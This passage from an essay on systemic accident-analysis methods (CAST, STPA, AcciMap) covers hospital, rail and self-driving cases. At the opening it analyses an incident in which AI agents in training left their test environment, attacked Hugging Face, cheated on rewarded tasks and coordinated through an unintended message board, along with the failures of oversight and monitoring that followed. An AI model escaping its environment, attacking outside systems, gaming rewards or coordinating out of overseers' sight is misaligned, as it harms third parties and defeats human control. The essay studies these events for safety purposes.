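| Controller | Contribution | Feedback received | Process model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face | Rewards during training; messages from other agents | Their reasoning wrongly assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer |
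| Training staff | Ran tasks that rewarded some cheating | Found much of it only in reviews after the incident | Not described |
| On-call responders | Advised on 27 June that the run could continue | An alert, which they traced to the benchmark and the message board | Not described |
| Leaders of incident response | Did not act on the message board before the attack | Not described in detail | Did not recognise the board's significance |
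| Whoever approved the restart | Let evaluations resume on 7 July | Presumably, news of the takeover and the repairs | Not described |
| Senior management | Not described | Not described | Not described |

In an ordinary accident, investigators can interview the people involved but have to guess about the machine. Here, more than a thousand transcripts record the agents' reasoning, but the beliefs of almost everyone above them are missing from the record. A few interviews with those people would probably improve the analysis more than another thousand transcripts.

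In the third row, the responders had an alert, identified its source and let the run continue. Agents in a cybersecurity test are supposed to probe computers, so the alert may have looked like the test working as intended. A hasty report would overlook this and blame the responders for poor oversight. OpenAI plans to define which behaviour requires escalation and to clarify who may pause or end a run, which suggests that neither was clear enough in June. An analyst would ask the responders whether they thought they had the authority to stop the run, and what the consequences of stopping it would have been.

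OpenAI is extending its automated monitoring of models' reasoning, with urgent alerts at any hour. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Monitoring alone would repeat what happened on 27 June, when people received a warning but let the run continue. More usefully, OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. They no longer have to prove that something is wrong before stopping it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a run automatically when nobody responds.

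How well that arrangement works still depends on the number of alerts, and OpenAI does not say how many it expects. If most are false and each one interrupts an expensive experiment, staff will be under pressure to dismiss them quickly, as Anthropic's reviewers did with warnings about training tasks.

### Looking for hazards in frontier AI

Other researchers have applied Leveson's theory to the most advanced AI systems, but to look for hazards in advance rather than to explain accidents. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) observed that AI companies' safety frameworks mention workshops and expert discussions but describe no systematic method for finding hazards. Mylius applied STPA to a hypothetical agent doing research inside an AI company and concluded that the method can identify causes that unstructured discussion may miss.

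An analyst can use the method without understanding how the model works internally. An analyst who checked the action "stop the evaluation" against Leveson's four types of unsafe control action would have found the problem of 27 June, if the control structure included the on-call staff.

Mylius also cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers found defects in a service by working part-time for five months, a modest effort for a large company. The engineers estimated that the same analysis, done before the service was built, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents, but they made this estimate after the incidents had occurred. Mylius suggests that language models could do more of the routine analysis. Given METR's experience with its AI analysts, a person would need to check that work closely.

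Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, wrote prompts to help analysts find AI-specific ways people could lose control of a system. The prompts cover each part of a control loop, including the controller's process model, the sensors that provide its feedback and the delays between them. The team tried them on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats.

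Barrett and colleagues limited their work to a simple control loop in operation. They left for later work systems with several AI agents and controllers that combine people and AI, and they did not try to address alignment. An analyst could have used their prompts to examine one ExploitGym agent and the barriers around it, but the attack on Hugging Face involved about 700 agents, which found one another through a service that nobody had intended for communication.

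## Is there evidence that the method changes the findings?

Accounts of the Tempe crash, the hospital accidents and the AI agents all list causes beyond the overseer, but that doesn't prove that systemic methods are the reason those causes were found. The NTSB found most of Uber's organisational failings without using CAST or an AcciMap. Researchers who choose those methods may already be inclined to look at management, and they often build on somebody else's report. Isolating the method's effect would require changing only the method while keeping the accident and the evidence the same. Nobody appears to have published a full experiment of this kind.

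### What a proper test needs

For the scan case, a researcher might recruit 120 hospital investigators and randomly assign each to CAST, AcciMap or the hospital's usual root cause analysis. Random assignment would keep the people most interested in management from all choosing CAST. Everyone would get the same amount of training and the same missed bleed to explain. Scorers who did not know which method each investigator used would count the factors beyond the radiologist, note which factor ranked first, and record whose behaviour each recommendation would change.

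The last measure of redirection is what people change afterwards, and testing it requires a working organisation. A group of hospitals could randomly assign each incident to an analysis method as it occurred, then check a year later which recommendations managers had carried out.

Giving every investigator the same complete file would be a mistake, because a method may help most by prompting someone to look for the staff rota, and a file that already contains the rota hides that benefit. In *Using simulated investigations for accident investigation studies*, Woodcock, Drury and colleagues (2005) criticised earlier research on investigators' bias on similar grounds, because real investigators have to decide what information to acquire as well as interpret it. They developed simulated investigations instead. In the scan case, the researcher would hold the rota, the supplier's notice and the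 software's logs, and release each one only to an investigator who asked for it.

The participants should be professionals. MacLean and Dror (2023), in *Measuring base-rate bias error in workplace safety investigators*, found that professional investigators were more biased than students towards blaming a person rather than the situation, and wrongly believed they were objective. A method that changes students' findings might therefore have little effect on those of professionals.

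A fair comparison of methods must also keep the severity of harm the same. Lea (2025), in *Producing effective and achievable safety strategies from adverse event investigations in healthcare*, gave participants scenarios that varied in how much harm patients suffered. When the harm was greater, participants rated staff as more responsible and were more likely to recommend punitive action, although they did not rate the incident as more avoidable. Expertise in patient safety reduced this bias but did not remove it. If a CAST analysis of a near miss and a root cause analysis of a death reach different findings, the difference may therefore be due to the outcome rather than the method.

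### Experiments on readers

The closest thing to a proper test asked people to read accident reports rather than investigate accidents. In *Accident Report Interpretation*, Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) randomly gave each of 93 construction-company staff one of three reports and asked for three corrective actions. All three reports described the same real incident, in which a fitter on a scaffold knocked a 3.8 kg tool through a gap. It fell 16 metres and landed about three metres from another crew.

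One version, the company's own report, presents events as a linear sequence and focuses on what the workers did wrong. Another sorts the strengths and weaknesses of factors such as the briefing, the tools and the work environment. The third includes each person's full account, even where the accounts conflict.

| Report | Actions aimed at the people involved |
|---|---|
| Company's linear account | 27 of 98 (28%) |
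| Systems analysis | 8 of 100 (8%) |
| Several accounts | 5 of 97 (5%) |

Only readers of the linear account asked for punishment. They did so four times, once asking the company to dismiss the mechanical crew immediately. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers counted each action as a separate observation, although each reader gave about three. Correcting for the extreme case, in which a reader's answers always agree, still gives a p-value of about 0.015.

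The cause of the difference is less clear, because the reports contained different facts. The two alternatives included background that the linear account left out, and Heraghty and colleagues accept that this may have swayed their readers. They reply that a report's style determines its content, which is often true in practice. But Heraghty wrote both alternatives for the experiment, so the extra facts also depended on one author who knew the experiment's purpose. A better-controlled experiment would present the same facts in all three formats.

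The researchers also defined a change to the system generously. One reader wanted to make tool lanyards compulsory and train all operatives to use them, and the researchers counted this as a system change even though the operatives would have to behave differently. By their count, 72% of the actions proposed by readers of the linear account were already aimed at the system.

Still, the experiment suggests how large a trial with investigators would have to be. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28% to 8%, a researcher would need about 57 independent recommendations per method. That means 19 investigators per method writing three each, or up to 57 if each person's three recommendations tend to be alike. Safety researchers have already run workshops of roughly that size.

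Experiments on crash journalism found a similar effect. Tara Goddard of Texas A&M University and colleagues rewrote news reports of road crashes, for instance changing "A pedestrian was hit and killed" to "A pedestrian was hit and killed by a car" (Rutgers, *Does news coverage of crashes affect perceived blame?*, 2020). According to BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet from a cycling campaign, text that focused on the driver reduced blame for the victim by 30%. Connecting the crash to others like it increased support for sidewalks, crosswalks and lower speeds. Changing the grammar only moved blame from one person to another, and readers considered the road's role only when they were given the added context.

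### Where published AcciMaps place the factors

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2019), in *What do applications of systems thinking accident analysis methods tell us*, reviewed 73 published studies. Of these, 43 used HFACS, 20 used AcciMap and six used CAST. The other four used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how ordinary variations in linked tasks can combine into an accident. Sixteen of the AcciMaps had the standard six levels, so their contents can be compared. Adding up the factors listed for each map gives these totals:

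| Level | Factors on 16 maps | Mean per map |
|---|---|---|
| Government | 51 | 3.2 |
| Regulators and associations | 81 | 5.1 |
| Company management and local government | 107 | 6.7 |
| Technical and operational management | 119 | 7.4 |
| Physical processes and people's activities | 215 | 13.4 |
| Equipment and surroundings | 129 | 8.1 |

The maps differ a great deal, with standard deviations of 8.0 for processes and activities and 3.1 for government. Of the 702 factors, 358 (51%) lie at management level or above. Hulme and colleagues emphasise how few are at government level, and worry that analysts are missing chances to prevent accidents by acting at higher levels.

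The tall fifth row combines people's actions with physical events, which can fill many boxes, so its height doesn't show how many mistakes front-line staff made. A map of a train derailment at Grayrigg, in the north of England, has 31 factors on that level, but only five are things people did. Most of the others describe how a piece of track gradually came apart. But a government decision may take up only one box, however much it influenced.

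The sources matter too, since nearly all the maps rely on official reports. A map of the contamination of British food with BSE ("mad cow disease") draws on a public inquiry, and half of its 46 factors concern government or regulators. A map of the 2009 Black Saturday bushfires in Australia draws on a royal commission and has 12 factors at government level, more than any other map. By contrast, a map of 226 incidents in outdoor recreation draws on reports from the organisations that ran the activities. It has 30 factors at the level of processes and activities and none at government level.

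Those differences might also reflect where the causes lay. Governments had more to do with the safety of beef than with a sprained ankle on a school hike. But governments also tend to set up broad inquiries when they suspect that the causes are widespread, so counting published factors cannot show whether the differences come from the accidents' causes or from the scope of the inquiries. Hulme and colleagues think the concentration of factors at the lower levels may come from the information available to analysts rather than from any consistent feature of accidents.

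The heavy use of official reports is the bigger problem for redirection. An analyst who has only the official report can rearrange its factors and notice what is missing, but cannot discover a decision that the investigators never recorded. The averages in the review don't show what AcciMap added, because that would require counting the factors at each level in the original report and comparing them with the map.

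The CAST studies may have the same problem. The six studies list an average of 49 control flaws each. Four of them count missing or inadequate feedback separately, and it accounts for only 11 of the 170 flaws in those four. That is surprisingly few for a method designed to look for it, but investigators who were not thinking about feedback probably would not have recorded where it was absent.

### Two accidents, several methods

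Comparing methods on the same accident at least rules out differences between accidents as a reason for different findings. Stanton and colleagues applied eight methods to the Tempe crash. *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis* (Underwood and Waterson, 2013) compares methods on the February 2007 derailment of an express train at Grayrigg, which killed one passenger and seriously injured 30 people.

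The train derailed at a set of points, the movable rails that divert trains from one track to another, because the bars that held the rails in position had failed. Five days earlier, a local manager had volunteered to carry out a routine visual check of the track but forgot to inspect the points. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that new rules on access to the track and a shortage of staff had led the manager to combine two inspections, and that nobody at a review meeting the next day had noticed the omission. The investigators also found that Network Rail, which owned the track, did not fully understand how to maintain such points.

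Underwood and Waterson applied STAMP, AcciMap and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's version of the Swiss cheese model to that official report. All three analyses included the forgotten inspection, the access rules and Network Rail's approach to maintenance. STAMP took about twice as long as either of the others, but it better showed the organisation's structure and the feedback that managers lacked. The other two showed the accident more clearly on one page. The AcciMap's government level was empty because the official report had no information for it.

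Analysis with the supposedly outdated model therefore identified much the same causes. Underwood and Waterson concluded that the model remains a viable choice, provided the investigator understands systems thinking. The bureau's standard diagram stops at the organisation, but they added a level above it for the regulator, because the official report covered the regulator's actions and the bureau had added such a level in earlier investigations. In this case, the analysts' judgement about what to include affected the scope of the analysis more than the standard diagram did.

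However, the study is a weak test of whether methods differ. The two researchers divided the analyses between them, checked each other's work, and discussed disagreements until they agreed, which would tend to make the results alike. They did not write recommendations, so the study can't be scored on the third measure.

A comparison of four analyses of the *Sewol* disaster gives a very different impression. The South Korean ferry capsized in April 2014, and more than 300 people died. In *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018) measured how much the causal factors overlapped in two AcciMap studies and two STAMP studies. The two STAMP studies overlapped by 65% and the two AcciMap studies by 38%. An AcciMap study and a STAMP study overlapped by as little as 8%.

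The 8% overlap looks like stronger evidence that the method changes the findings than it is. Different teams wrote the four studies, and with only two teams per method, nobody can separate the effect of STAMP from the effect of the people who chose it. The methods also produce different kinds of statement. In the scan case, an AcciMap might contain "management halved the evening staff", while a CAST analysis might contain "management believed that the accuracy measured at purchase would last". A strict scorer would find no overlap between these statements, though both describe the reasons for one decision.

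The scores depend on such judgements. *Four studies, two methods and one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2017), an earlier paper on the same four studies, put the overlap at 61% for STAMP and 31% for AcciMap. Their interpretation of the recommendations also changed. In 2017 they wrote that each study's recommendations reflected the analyst's focus and knowledge. A year later they reported that the STAMP studies had made a wider range of recommendations, across several levels, and that the AcciMap studies had concentrated on the system as a whole. Both descriptions may be accurate, but if the analyst's knowledge explains the recommendations, the method had less influence on them.

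### Do analysts who use the same method agree?

Branford's participants disagreed with each other when using AcciMap, although some of their differences were trivial and better instructions might have removed others. When people using the same method disagree, a difference between one AcciMap analysis and one CAST analysis is weak evidence that the method changes the findings.

Later researchers have measured such disagreement with signal detection theory, which counts what two analysts both leave out as well as what they both include. The AcciMap of the scan case has 11 factors. An arrow could run from any factor to any of the other ten, which makes 110 possible arrows, and the map has ten of them. Suppose that a second analyst also draws ten, and that five are the same:

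| | Second analyst draws the arrow | Second analyst does not |
|---|---|---|
| First analyst draws the arrow | 5 hits | 5 false alarms |
| First analyst does not | 5 misses | 95 correct rejections |

The hit rate is hits divided by hits plus misses, or 5/10 = 0.5. The false-alarm rate is false alarms divided by false alarms plus correct rejections, or 5/100 = 0.05. The analysts agree about 100 of the 110 possible arrows, but 95 of those are arrows that neither drew.

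The Matthews correlation coefficient combines all four numbers. With H for hits, M for misses, FA for false alarms and CR for correct rejections, it is:

(H × CR − FA × M) / √((H + FA)(H + M)(CR + FA)(CR + M))

In the example, the score is (5 × 95 − 5 × 5) / √(10 × 10 × 100 × 100) = 450/1,000 = 0.45. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Researchers treat about 0.2 as weak, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as strong.

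In the largest reliability study, Hulme and colleagues trained safety practitioners to use CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet, a newer method that assigns contributing factors to a network of tasks. Thirty people analysed the Tempe crash with each method, at an hour per analysis, and repeated the analyses four weeks later. The researchers made 90 comparisons between a person's first and second attempts, and 270 between different people, using ten of the more experienced participants.

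| Matthews coefficient | AcciMap | CAST | AcciNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same analyst, four weeks apart (mean) | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Different analysts (median) | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.34 |

In the example with ten arrows each, a score of 0.31 would mean that the analysts shared fewer than four arrows, and 0.49 that they shared between five and six. AcciMap's arrows were the least repeatable part of any method. When people drew a second map, about 36% of its arrows had appeared on their first. When different people's maps were compared, the typical figure was 27%. People were much more consistent in choosing a level for each factor, with hit rates of 76% against their own earlier work and 57% against each other's.

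Analysts using CAST agreed with each other more than those using AcciMap did, but the tasks were not equally hard. AcciMap users had 37 factors to place and could connect any of them. CAST users had 17 factors to match to a control structure that the researchers had already drawn, and then to sort into categories of control or feedback failure. Analysts who had to draw their own control structure would probably agree less. Most participants were also new to the methods. Before the training, only eight of the 30 rated their expertise in AcciMap as medium or high, and only two did so for CAST.

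Most importantly, the researchers gave every participant the contributing factors. This was a sensible way to isolate how people sort and connect the factors, but it means the study cannot show whether CAST or AcciMap helps an investigator find a cause that another method would miss.

*Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study in the same programme, compared practitioners' results with an expert analysis. All three methods scored moderately, and the researchers judged none of them satisfactory. They call this a test of validity, but it measures agreement with experts, who could be wrong. For most accidents, nobody has a complete list of the true causes to check the results against.

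Agreement also seems weakest on organisational factors and causal links, where systemic methods are supposed to add most. The three teams of Scottish patient-safety staff who mapped the same heart procedure drew 15, 21 and 31 causal links. According to Hulme and colleagues' summary, the teams identified factors more consistently at the level of people and processes than at the organisational level. Igene's practitioners also agreed on few of the causal links in the Septra overdose. A hospital that commissions one AcciMap may therefore get a fairly dependable account of what happened on the ward but a much less dependable one of how management contributed.

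### "What you look for is what you find"

The best-known argument that methods shape findings comes from Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009), in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*. The Institution of Chemical Engineers uses a motto from this paper in its warning about shallow investigations. Lundberg and colleagues examined eight investigation manuals and found that all of them used what they call complex linear models of how accidents happen, a type that includes the Swiss cheese model. They argue that the causes an investigator finds reflect the assumptions in the manual, and that those causes then typically become the problems people try to fix, a step they call "what you find is what you fix".

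If they are right, a hospital can change its findings by changing its manual. But investigators may ignore the manual or, as at Grayrigg, extend it.

The motto is also a warning to people who use systemic methods. An AcciMap has a row for government, and an analyst who sees an empty row will look for something to put in it. Suppose a researcher added a row for hospital architecture. Some analysts would surely report that the reading room was too far from the emergency department. That would show that the row had prompted them, but not that the distance had delayed the diagnosis. A good trial could include such a row as a placebo, to measure how many factors analysts report when prompted without any reason to expect them.

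To show that an added factor contributed to an accident, investigators need different evidence, such as a rerun of the patient's scan on the old software or the track test of Volvo's brakes after the Tempe crash. Neither CAST nor AcciMap includes such tests, though a good map can help investigators choose which ones to run.

Finding a factor doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it either. In the companion study *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg and colleagues (2010) examined what determines an investigation's recommendations besides the causes it identifies. They point out that researchers seldom apply modern accident models to the investigation itself, although the same kinds of factors influence investigators and operators. A hospital's investigator could identify the staffing cut but recommend a refresher course because they know the year's budget is fixed.

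A similar pattern may be common in healthcare. Lea reviewed research on local investigations and found that recommendations tended to focus on individuals' behaviour rather than on weaknesses in the system. Listing more factors would not have helped much if the recommendations were still directed at the same people.

CAST and AcciMap are designed to produce more findings, and they probably do, at least for an investigator who would otherwise have stopped at the overseer. There is much less evidence that they change the recommendations. In 2019, Hulme and colleagues proposed checking whether the recommendations in each published study match its findings. This would cost far less than a trial and would at least show how often analysts who found a fault in management recommended that management fix it.

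## Do these methods explain more, or only move the blame upward?

A longer list of causes is useful only if the added causes help explain the accident. James Reason, whose own models had led investigators to look for weaknesses in management, was one of the first people to doubt that the added causes always help.

### Has the search gone too far back?

In 1997 Reason wrote that "the pendulum may have swung too far" towards errors remote from the accident in time and place. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), a history of the Swiss cheese model, treats this as the first criticism of his approach. It also quotes *Who moved my (Swiss) cheese?* (Young, Shorrock and colleagues, 2004), which warned air safety investigators that rigid use of the model could become a "desperate witch-hunt for the latent offenders". Young and colleagues thought the main factor in some accidents might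 simply be human error in the traditional sense.

The objection can be set out in three steps:

1. To explain an accident, a cause has to help show why it happened on that day and not on another.
2. Weak regulation, tight budgets and pressure to produce are there every day, including at companies that have no accidents.
3. Such factors therefore explain very little about any one accident.

Thorough investigators will also find such factors almost anywhere. According to Larouzee and Le Coze, Reason expected any inquiry to uncover latent conditions, and more of them the deeper it went. Even if the radiologist in the scan case had caught the bleed, an investigator who spent a month at the hospital could still have found the staffing cut, the misdirected notice and the untested update.

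The first step is too strict, because a condition can be present every day and still make accidents more frequent. Suppose radiologists miss 1% of the bleeds in unflagged scans when they have six minutes per scan, and 2% when they have three. With 120 unflagged scans every evening, the hospital would miss about two bleeds a year before the staffing cut and four after it. After the cut, about 361 evenings a year would still pass without a missed bleed, yet the cut would account for half of the misses.

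In *Achieving a safe culture*, Reason (1998) argued that when different people keep having the same kind of accident, something about the workplace or the system must be contributing. But he also asked whether that was enough of an explanation, since people in the same conditions don't always act unsafely. The staffing cut helps explain why the hospital misses four bleeds a year, but an analyst still needs the details of that evening to explain why it missed this one.

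Counting accidents is a slow way to check such a claim. The hospital would need more than ten years at each staffing level to have an 80% chance of distinguishing two misses a year from four. A trial comparing three-minute and six-minute readings would be quicker.

Another option is to compare organisations. Reason (1997) noted that airlines around the world fly similar aircraft with similarly trained crews, yet in 1995 a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million, a 42-fold difference. He thought safety culture probably explained most of it. The figures suggest that differences between airlines matter a great deal, but they don't separate the effect of culture from that of other factors. Airlines also differ in resources, as Reason acknowledged, and one crash can make a small airline look far more dangerous than it is.

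Comparing an accident with uneventful days can also reveal causes that the accident file leaves out. Hollnagel and Macleod argue in *The imperfections of accident analysis* that investigators have to know how work is actually done, and why it goes right, before they can understand what went wrong. Perhaps the radiologists usually coped with the queue by phoning a colleague on another ward, and that colleague was on leave on the evening of the accident. An analyst who studied only that evening would find the rota but miss the informal arrangement that had made it workable.

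Every accident has infinitely many conditions without which it would not have happened, including the injured worker coming in that day. To decide how far back to go, Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, recommends concentrating on the conditions that somebody has the capacity to control. This shortens the list, but somebody controls almost every factor on an AcciMap, up to the act of parliament, so an analyst still has to work out which ones mattered.

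### Hindsight about managers

Hindsight can distort judgements of managers as well as overseers. Managers make many spending cuts, most of which nobody investigates, but an inquiry examines the one that came before an accident. Because the investigator knows how the staffing cut turned out, it may look reckless, just as the radiologist's miss looked careless.

Partly because of this problem, Reason changed his term from "latent failures" in 1990 to "latent conditions" by 1997. Larouzee and Le Coze trace the change to John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who worked with him. Wreathall argued that a decision can leave a weakness in a system without being a mistake.

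CAST should protect managers as well as overseers from being judged in hindsight, because the analyst has to record the context and beliefs of every controller. In practice, analysts do this unevenly. Wong's hospital team found out why department managers made their decisions, but the CAST analyses of the radiotherapy incident and the Tempe crash recorded little or nothing of what managers believed.

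In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) say investigators should generally assume good faith in the people who manage a system as well as those who operate it. This is hard to reconcile with their claim that people knew of the hazards behind famous disasters beforehand, and that social, political and economic pressures kept organisations from acting. In one of their examples, an internal test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt its bond holdings, and the bank's risk staff responded by changing the assumptions in their model. About two and a half years later, the bank sold bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it.

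That example is fairly strong because the warning and the response both came well before the outcome. Still, the fact that managers were warned means less if they receive many warnings and most come to nothing. Suppose the hospital's managers turned down 30 requests for staff in one year, each warning about patients' safety. An investigator who reads only the request from radiology will conclude that the managers ignored a clear warning. One who reads all 30 might find that the managers could not afford to grant them all, or that they never asked any department for figures, which would be a much better criticism.

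It can be fair to judge managers differently from the overseer. The radiologist had three minutes to decide about one scan, while management had months to decide about the rota and could have tried the new staffing for a few weeks and measured the misses. "It made sense at the time" is a weaker defence for someone who had the time and authority to find out more.

### Does anyone still answer for it?

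If the rota explains the radiologist's miss, the board's instruction explains the rota, and the government's budget explains the instruction, everyone has an excuse. Kroll and colleagues describe a "problem of many hands" in AI development, where so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to say who is responsible. They see this as a way for companies to escape responsibility, and a company could use a crowded AcciMap the same way.

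Their own passage on the Tempe crash shows how a systemic account can excuse too much. They describe the operator as a moral crumple zone and attribute her inattention to the complacency that comes with watching automation, but they don't mention the television show playing on her phone.

The usual reply is that explaining conduct and judging it are different tasks. Leveson wants investigators to keep going after they have found someone to blame, because the purpose is to prevent the next accident. In *Punishing People or Learning from Failure?*, Sidney Dekker calls human error the starting point of an investigation, not its conclusion, and thinks punishing individuals quickly leads back to the old view of error. In another paper, he warns that formal scrutiny cuts off sources of information about real safety problems.

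Lawyers have a stop rule suited to their own purpose. *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation* (Abrams, 2023) describes a legal doctrine in which a court traces an injury back through its causes until it reaches someone who absorbs the responsibility. If the radiologist had been negligent, a court might stop there, while a safety investigator would continue to the rota, and both could be right. The danger is that a hospital will use the court's stopping point to decide what to repair, or the investigator's longer path to argue that nobody was negligent.

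Reason's idea of just culture, as a tribute in Flight Safety Australia describes it, was that individuals and organisations share responsibility for safety. Under just-culture schemes, the common tests for recklessness are whether the person knowingly took a serious risk without good reason, and whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same. Most colleagues would behave like a radiologist who passes a scan after three minutes because the queue is long, but not like one who watches football instead of reading the scans.

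The comparison with colleagues can be too lenient. If half the drivers in a fleet use their phones while driving, many colleagues of a driver caught doing so would have done the same. That is good evidence of poor supervision, but it doesn't make the driver's conduct acceptable. Investigators can ask the same questions about managers. A manager who had seen a trial in which the new rota doubled the number of missed bleeds, and introduced it anyway without telling anyone, would have knowingly taken a serious risk.

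Holding people accountable may also prevent accidents. Reason's classification of unsafe acts separates errors (slips, lapses and mistakes) from violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. A penalty is unlikely to prevent a slip, because nobody chooses to make one, but the risk of dismissal may deter a driver from choosing to reach for a phone. Kroll and colleagues argue similarly that meaningful self-regulation by companies depends partly on incentives that make it costly to ignore documented hazards.

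This argument is compatible with Dekker's warning, because employees may hide honest mistakes if they expect punishment and use their phones if they expect none. A company can allow for both by announcing in advance which conduct it will punish and checking for it. Uber had made such an announcement at Tempe, but its supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

### When a finished analysis passes for safety

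A company can also mistake a completed systemic analysis for proof that its system is safe. Kroll and colleagues mainly criticise developers who treat good test scores as such proof, but they see a similar risk with STAMP, even though they recommend it for AI. An analysis is valid only inside the boundary that the analyst has drawn, and the more detailed it is, the easier it is to forget what lies outside.

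Success is also hard to observe, because an unsafe system can go a year without an accident. If the hospital missed an average of two bleeds a year, it would still miss none in about one year in seven. If such a year followed a CAST, management could credit the analysis for a result that was due to chance.

People may not agree on what the finished diagram means. Larouzee and Le Coze describe Thomas Perneger's 2005 survey of health professionals who said they were comfortable with the Swiss cheese model. Only 30% identified an active error as one of the holes, and about half thought the arrow through the slices led to an error, when it represents the path to an accident.

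Kroll and colleagues give other examples of safety work that can become a ritual. Companies fill in documents that nobody uses to make decisions. They appoint an official critic, although experiments have found that a devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues know the dissent is a formality. An employee may be free to raise a concern, but the concern may change nothing unless the organisation has agreed beforehand that it will be decisive.

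They find a partial remedy in Google's site reliability engineering. Each service has an error budget, a set amount of allowed failure, and new launches can be delayed once it is used up. Executives can often overrule the delay, but the practice is designed to make that difficult and requires a postmortem. The hospital could similarly decide not to install any update that misses more than 20 of its 200 known bleeds, no matter who wants it. An STPA might lead to that rule, but patients benefit only if somebody refuses an update because of it.

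Adding rules can cause new problems. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents come from complexity, and extra controls make a system more complex. Leveson answers, and Kroll and colleagues agree, that a control can help if engineers derive it from an explicit model of the system and keep checking it against that model. Redesigning the system to remove the hazard is better, because it can reduce both risk and complexity. Kroll and colleagues leave open how well STAMP will work for AI systems, whose behaviour developers specify largely through examples instead of step-by-step rules.

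### A test for an organisational cause

An investigator can meet much of this criticism by asking four questions about any proposed organisational cause:

1. **Presence:** What evidence shows that the condition existed at the time?
2. **Mechanism:** By what steps did it contribute to this event?
3. **Comparison:** What happened at times or places where the condition was absent?
4. **Alternative:** What could someone have done differently, given what they knew and could afford?

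The second and third questions resemble the requirements for what Hopkins calls a statistical cause, such as smoking as a cause of lung cancer. The association has to survive attempts to rule out other explanations, and there has to be a plausible theory of why it exists. The fourth question limits hindsight, because the investigator has to name an option that was open before the accident.

In this invented scheme, a company tests automated delivery vans from two depots, with one safety driver in each van. Both depots give drivers a break after two hours, until the south depot drops it to save money. Two months later, in the third hour of a shift, one of the south depot's vans does not brake for a cyclist, and the driver reacts too late. To check attention, every van occasionally lights a lamp that the driver has to switch off. The inquiry considers two claims:

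| Question | "Dropping the break contributed" | "The lack of a national licence for safety drivers contributed" |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The van's log shows that the driver had worked for 2 hours 50 minutes without a break | No such licence existed |
| Mechanism | The cab camera shows the driver's eyelids drooping for the last ten minutes | Unclear; the driver had already passed a company course that covered everything in the proposed licence |
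| Comparison | In the third hour, drivers missed 50 of 1,000 lamps at the south depot and 20 of 1,000 at the north; before the change, both depots missed about 2% | In a neighbouring country that requires the licence, the company's drivers miss just as many lamps on the same rota |
| Alternative | The north depot kept the break by employing a relief driver | Parliament could have passed a licensing law |

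The claim about the break is sound. It would be much weaker if the camera had shown the driver watching a film from the start of the shift, because the missing break would explain little. The claim about the licence is unsound, although no such licence existed and Parliament could have introduced one. Those two facts would be enough to put the missing licence on many AcciMaps. A licence that limited drivers' hours might have helped, but that is a different claim, which the inquiry would have to test separately.

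Even the sound claim is uncertain. Without the break, drivers missed five lamps in every hundred, and judging by the north depot's figures, they would have missed two of those even with it. If lapses on the road follow the same pattern, there is about a 60% chance that a break would have prevented this one.

A figure of 60% would not meet one official standard. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) reported that the Australian Transport Safety Bureau took "probably" to mean at least 66% when it judged whether human behaviour had contributed to an accident. A coroner questioned that threshold and said issues of high and low relevance should not need the same level of proof. The missing break would still count as a contributing factor under ICAO's looser definition.

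The comparison is hardest to make for causes high in the hierarchy. A company can compare two depots, but every depot in the country works under the same law, so an investigator has to look abroad or wait for the law to change. Demanding a comparison for every cause would therefore push findings back towards the driver. Where no comparison exists, the investigator can still report the cause as possible and say what evidence is missing. The proof needed also depends on how someone plans to use the finding. The company could reasonably restore the break if there were a 60% chance that dropping it contributed to the accident, but it would need stronger evidence to dismiss the manager who dropped it.

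## Who writes the report, and how does that shape what it finds?

To test an organisational cause, an investigator has to know what managers had been told, what they could afford and which targets they were trying to meet. The organisation under investigation usually holds the only records of these things, and no method of analysis can replace them. If the hospital in the scan case withholds its board's papers, a CAST analyst will write "not described" beside the board.

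Access depends on who the investigator works for. Four kinds of author might report on the missed bleed:

| Author | Access to the board's papers | Main purpose | What could keep the staffing cut out of the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety investigator | Can usually demand them | Prevent the next missed bleed | The case falls outside the investigator's remit |
| The hospital | Already has them | Learn from the accident, and limit the damage to itself | Managers approve the text |
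| Outside evaluator | Sees what the hospital agrees to show | Answer the questions in the agreement | The agreement covers only the software |
| Court or prosecutor | Can order the hospital to produce them | Decide who is liable | Nobody sues, or the case settles early |

### Inspectors who do not assign blame

In *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers*, Macrae (2021) proposed air-crash investigators as the model for investigating AI. They are nicknamed tin kickers because they pick through wreckage. In the film, Blade Runners hunt and destroy rogue androids. For Macrae they represent a style of governance that looks for one deviant part or person, punishes it for breaking a standard, and works in secret. Air-crash investigators study the whole system, including the regulator, and ask why unexpected behaviour made sense at the time. They involve everyone concerned but keep the final say over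 their findings.

In this short essay, Macrae argues mainly by analogy. Britain has had an air accident investigation body since 1915, so its investigators have had a century to build expertise and trust. Macrae does not settle which legal powers an investigator of AI accidents would need.

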